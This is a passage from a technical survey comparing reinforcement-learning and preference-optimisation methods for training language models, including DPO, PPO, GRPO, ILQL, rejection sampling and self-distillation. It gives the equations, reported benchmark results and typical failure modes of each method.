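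The match holds only for the first update on a batch. After that the policy has changed, and further updates keep raising the probability of the same responses. If the policy were trained to convergence on unlimited samples from a fixed model, it would become that model with its wrong responses removed. This is the limit of the KL-penalised optimum as $\beta$ goes to zero. Real datasets are finite, and easy prompts dominate them because a prompt with a 90% pass rate supplies 18 times as many correct responses as one with a 5% rate.

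Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared expert iteration with PPO on two sets of mathematical word problems, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round of expert iteration, the model wrote 96 responses per problem, and a fresh copy of the pretrained model learned from the distinct correct ones. The figures are accuracy with the most likely token at every step:

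| | GSM8K after SFT, 7B / 13B | GSM8K without SFT, 7B / 13B | SVAMP without SFT, 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on rewards | 41% / 48% | 5% / 3% | 6% / 5% |
| Expert iteration | 48% / 53% | 31% / 40% | 58% / 69% |
| PPO | 44% / 51% | 32% / 41% | 44% / 51% |

Expert iteration performed best, by a clear margin on SVAMP and a small one on GSM8K after SFT. On GSM8K, it used about ten times as many responses as PPO, which used 60,000, but both methods took about a day because PPO's memory needs slowed it down.

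Havrilla's team offers two explanations. First, text generation has no random transitions, and imitation is known to work well in such settings. Second, neither method explored much beyond what the starting model could already do. With 96 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 72% of GSM8K after SFT and 76% after half as much SFT, close to the 77% that PPO reached. The PPO runs are also weak evidence of how PPO would perform with a good critic, because the critic shared most of its layers with the policy to save memory and had only a small branch of its own.

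The result may not carry over to human preferences, where Havrilla and colleagues note that earlier work found that PPO performed better. They suggest that PPO's clipping and KL penalty, which plain expert iteration lacks, limit how far the policy can exploit a flawed reward model.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling of responses. It starts from the KL-penalised optimum, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

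$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Every policy is thus the best policy for some reward function, and its own probabilities reveal which one. The reward model's loss, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ leaves

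$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The gradient shows what training does with a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

A training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.12 once $m$ reaches 2, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have less influence on the update. All tokens in a response share the same weight.

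The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so both can become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has judged. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. The reference model writes A or B with equal probability and never C, and the data contain one comparison, in which A beats B. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time has a DPO loss of zero, because it never writes B. The KL-penalised objective rules this policy out, since the reference model gives C no probability. Gradient training from the reference model wouldn't reach C either, but real models give almost every response some small probability. In a test with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO increased the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although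 that response was missing from the data.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, advises against DPO when the preference data cover few of the possible answers. DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses. These win rates followed the same curve that Gao's team had found for PPO, and correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

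### DPO against PPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead of DPO in dialogue and far ahead in programming. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest ties. For programming they used a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model and two sets of competition problems. On APPS, DPO trained on the model's own attempts, which a test suite had labelled:

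| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | – | – | 0.0% |
| DPO on the model's own attempts | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

DPO scored 0% because its training run failed and the model ended up writing meaningless code. PPO was also tuned more carefully than DPO. With a batch of 64, it scored only 18.0% on the introductory problems, less than half of the SFT model's score. Normalising advantages, enlarging the batch and slowly updating the reference model raised this to 44.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did no better than SFT.

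The gap between PPO and DPO was much smaller when Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five preference datasets. PPO's average over 11 benchmarks was higher on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Its largest leads over DPO were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), while it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, since DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

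Changing DPO's formula has brought little improvement. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO and 19 modified versions, five times each. No modified version was significantly better than DPO on GSM8K after correction for multiple comparisons, and SimPO, which drops the reference model, was significantly worse.

Li also compared DPO with other training methods. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0%, SFT 54.4%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%. At 7 billion, where Li did not run GRPO, the order of the other three reversed, with SimPO at 85.8%, DPO at 83.9% and SFT at 76.4%. The reversal is mostly due to formatting, because the test accepted only answers in a fixed format. With a more lenient reading, SimPO would drop to about 81% and SFT would rise to about 80%.

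### Offline value learning

Fixed data can also train a value function. Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), a method from 2022, learns from recorded text with rewards attached, such as old customer conversations. It suits tasks where new attempts are expensive or impossible. One network output, $Q(s,a)$, learns the expected return of writing token $a$ after text $s$ from the value of the next state:

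$$\big(r_t+V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,y_t)\big)^2$$

A second output, $V(s)$, is trained to match $Q$ with a squared error weighted by $\tau$ when $V$ is too low and by $1-\tau$ when it is too high. Suppose the data contain two next tokens equally often, with $Q$ values of 1 and 0. An ordinary squared error would give $V=0.5$, but $\tau=0.9$ gives $V=0.9$, close to the value of the better token. The method thus estimates the value of continuing with good tokens, using only tokens that occur in the data.

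ILQL doesn't have to retrain the policy. It steers a model that has learned to imitate the data by changing its token probabilities during generation:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

If the model gives equal probability to two tokens with $Q$ values of 0.8 and 0.3, a strength of $\eta = 4$ raises the higher-valued token's probability from 0.5 to 0.88. The formula has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum, applied to one token at a time. Unlike PPO's critic, the value network has to run whenever the model is in use.

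The main danger is that $Q$ is unreliable for tokens that are rare in the data, and steering favours tokens with high values even when those values are overestimated. ILQL therefore adds a penalty that lowers the values of rare tokens. It also computes its targets from its own predictions at the next token, so in a long response the reward propagates back one token at a time, as it does for a PPO critic at $\lambda=0$.

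Return-conditioned training is a simpler way to learn from fixed data. It labels each recorded step by how well things went afterwards, then gives the model the label for success when the model is used. Havrilla and colleagues applied this method to reasoning by labelling steps as good or bad. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 45% on GSM8K, compared with 48% for expert iteration, although its training data came from the expert-iteration model. It often wrote valid steps after a "bad" label, so it had not learned what the labels meant.

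### On-policy self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation, which several groups developed in 2026, replaces the reward with a better-informed copy of the model. The student writes a response as usual. A teacher, which is a copy of the same model, reads the student's text together with extra information $z$, such as a worked solution. The student then learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the loss at a prefix $s$ as

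$$\ell(s,z)=\sum_a\min\Big(q(a\mid s,z)\log\frac{q(a\mid s,z)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)},\ 0.05\Big)$$

where $q$ is the teacher. Without the cap of 0.05, this is the KL divergence between teacher and student. The cap keeps a few tokens from dominating the loss. If the teacher gives a token 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, the term would be 0.53.

On-policy distillation gives a much denser training signal, because the teacher provides a target for every token in the vocabulary at every position. A critic predicts only one number per position, and a final reward is one number per response. The student also generates the training text, so the text stays current as the student changes.

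Self-distillation, however, changes the objective by training the student to match the teacher's behaviour, whereas a privileged critic used only as a baseline leaves the best policy unchanged. If the problem is 17 × 23 and the teacher has been told that the answer is 391, it may give a high probability to writing "391" straight away. The student then learns to state answers without working them out, which leads it to guess on new problems.

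*Le Critique*, which proposes privileged critics as an alternative, reports that several self-distillation methods needed extra stabilisation and careful tuning to match GRPO. It also acknowledges that self-distillation has an advantage, because the teacher can use feedback on the finished response, such as a failed test, but a critic used as a baseline must not receive such feedback.

### Fresh or fixed data

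DPO and PPO differ in several ways at once, so PPO's lead in 2024 doesn't reveal its cause. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, kept DPO's loss and changed only how often the latest policy supplied the responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics with a verifier and on user requests with a reward model:

| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
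|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Fresh responses account for most of the difference. When trained on them, DPO matched GRPO on mathematics. Refreshing the responses every 100 updates was enough for mathematics, but training with the reward model was unstable at that interval. DPO's lead over GRPO on user requests is less certain, because GRPO scored higher on another benchmark with a different judge, 54.3 to 50.4.

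Xu and colleagues had seen the same effect in a test of safe behaviour. After DPO on existing data, the model gave safe responses 55.4% of the time if it had first been trained on a different kind of text, and 71.8% if it had first had SFT on the dataset's safe responses. Four rounds of DPO on newly generated and labelled responses reached 99.9%, similar to PPO's 99.5%, but PPO's responses were still rated much more helpful.

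Training on fresh data can still be unstable. In Lanchantin's mathematics runs, both DPO and GRPO made the policy's output much less varied. With a fixed reference model, online DPO's responses could also become drastically shorter, and the reward fell along with their length.

### Learning from good responses only

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, gave rejection sampling fresh responses too. In each iteration, the policy wrote four responses to each of 1,024 mathematics problems, from a pool of about 860,000. RAFT is their name for imitating the correct responses, and RAFT++ adds PPO's clipped probability ratio. The figures are averages over three benchmarks:

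| Method | Learns from wrong responses | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | – |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

With fresh data, imitating only the correct responses came within a point of GRPO. RAFT++, which trains this way, learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations. Its output then became much less varied, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit kept the output more varied and improved the later results.

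RAFT++'s baseline of zero probably explains part of this. When every response to a prompt is correct, the true gradient is nearly zero, but RAFT++ still reinforces whichever responses it sampled. These updates cancel out on average, but each one makes the sampled wording slightly more likely. A group baseline gives such responses an advantage of zero.

Training on wrong responses can also do harm. The REINFORCE runs used rewards of 1 and −1, so when all four responses to a prompt were wrong, training made each of them less likely. Leaving out such prompts brought most of the improvement over plain REINFORCE. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's strength comes from ignoring these prompts. The evidence is puzzling, however, because subtracting the group average also gives these responses an advantage of zero, yet that change alone did not raise the reward.

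The gap is much wider when rejection sampling has fixed data and few prompts. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on synthetic counting problems. Rejection sampling drew 192 responses per prompt from the base model, once, and trained on the correct ones, with the best of nine settings for each prompt set. GRPO used a single recipe without tuning. The base model scored 67.3% on 300 new problems:

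| Training prompts | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| The 73 mixed prompts that the base model solved in 1 to 7 of 8 attempts | 66.9% | 77.8% |

In the first two rows, both methods had 19,200 responses. GRPO led by 8 to 11 points, and still by at least 6 when Chaudhry counted every cut-off response in the way least favourable to GRPO. Restricting rejection sampling to the 73 informative prompts did not help, so the fact that GRPO ignores uniform groups doesn't explain its lead in this experiment.

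Chaudhry then ran rejection sampling in three rounds, collecting new responses from the improved model. This raised the score on the 73 prompts from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO. The remaining gap combines the effects of several differences. GRPO also learned from wrong responses, refreshed its data 300 times, and used a higher learning rate. It sampled every prompt equally, while only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses in the mixed set came from hard prompts. Most of GRPO's gain with mixed prompts was on hard test problems, where it scored 58.0%, compared with 29.0% for the base model.

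The two studies are compatible. Rejection sampling nearly matches GRPO when it has many prompts and its responses are constantly refreshed, but it falls well behind when responses are drawn only once from the base model. Chaudhry's result covers one task and one small model. The 3.2-point gain from new rounds is also uncertain, because re-evaluating the same model on another machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

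GRPO's gain in Chaudhry's experiment was in reliability. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model already solved 98% of a 100-problem sample, and the GRPO models solved 96% to 97%.

### Token-level credit

Comparisons across these families give little evidence that an ordinary critic helps. In Xiong's experiments, PPO trained on fresh data, including wrong responses, and estimated a value for every token, yet it scored below GRPO on both models and also below RAFT++. PPO mostly used a software library's recommended settings, so the result doesn't apply to the improved critics in later work.

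Rewarding intermediate steps did not help either. When Havrilla's team gave PPO extra reward for matching steps in a reference solution, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43%, compared with 44% without it. They suspect the extra reward taught the policy to copy particular solutions.

The case for finer credit rests instead on comparisons among policy-gradient methods, such as VinePPO against PPO and SAO against GRPO.

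### Requirements and typical failures

The table assumes that a reward model provides the scores where a method needs them. A verifier removes that network from memory.

| Method | Data needed | Networks in memory | Starting model | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Prompts from users | Policy and reward model, at use time | Any model that sometimes answers well | High cost per request; picks responses that fool the reward model |
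| Rejection sampling, expert iteration | Prompts and a way to score responses | Policy; reward model while sampling | Base or SFT model that sometimes succeeds | Easy prompts dominate; output loses variety |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Policy and reference model | SFT model trained on similar responses | Probability moves to responses that nobody judged |
| Offline value learning (ILQL) | Recorded text with rewards | Imitation model and value network, also at use time | Model trained to imitate the records | False high values for rare tokens |
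| On-policy self-distillation | Prompts and extra information for the teacher | Policy and teacher copy | Model that can make use of the extra information | Student copies steps it can't justify from the prompt |
| GRPO, RLOO | Prompts and a way to score responses | Policy and reward model; often a reference model | Base or SFT model that sometimes succeeds | No signal from uniform groups; slow rollouts delay the group |
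| PPO | Prompts and a way to score responses | Policy, critic and reward model; often a reference model | Base or SFT model that sometimes succeeds, plus a trained critic for long tasks | Inaccurate critic misdirects credit |
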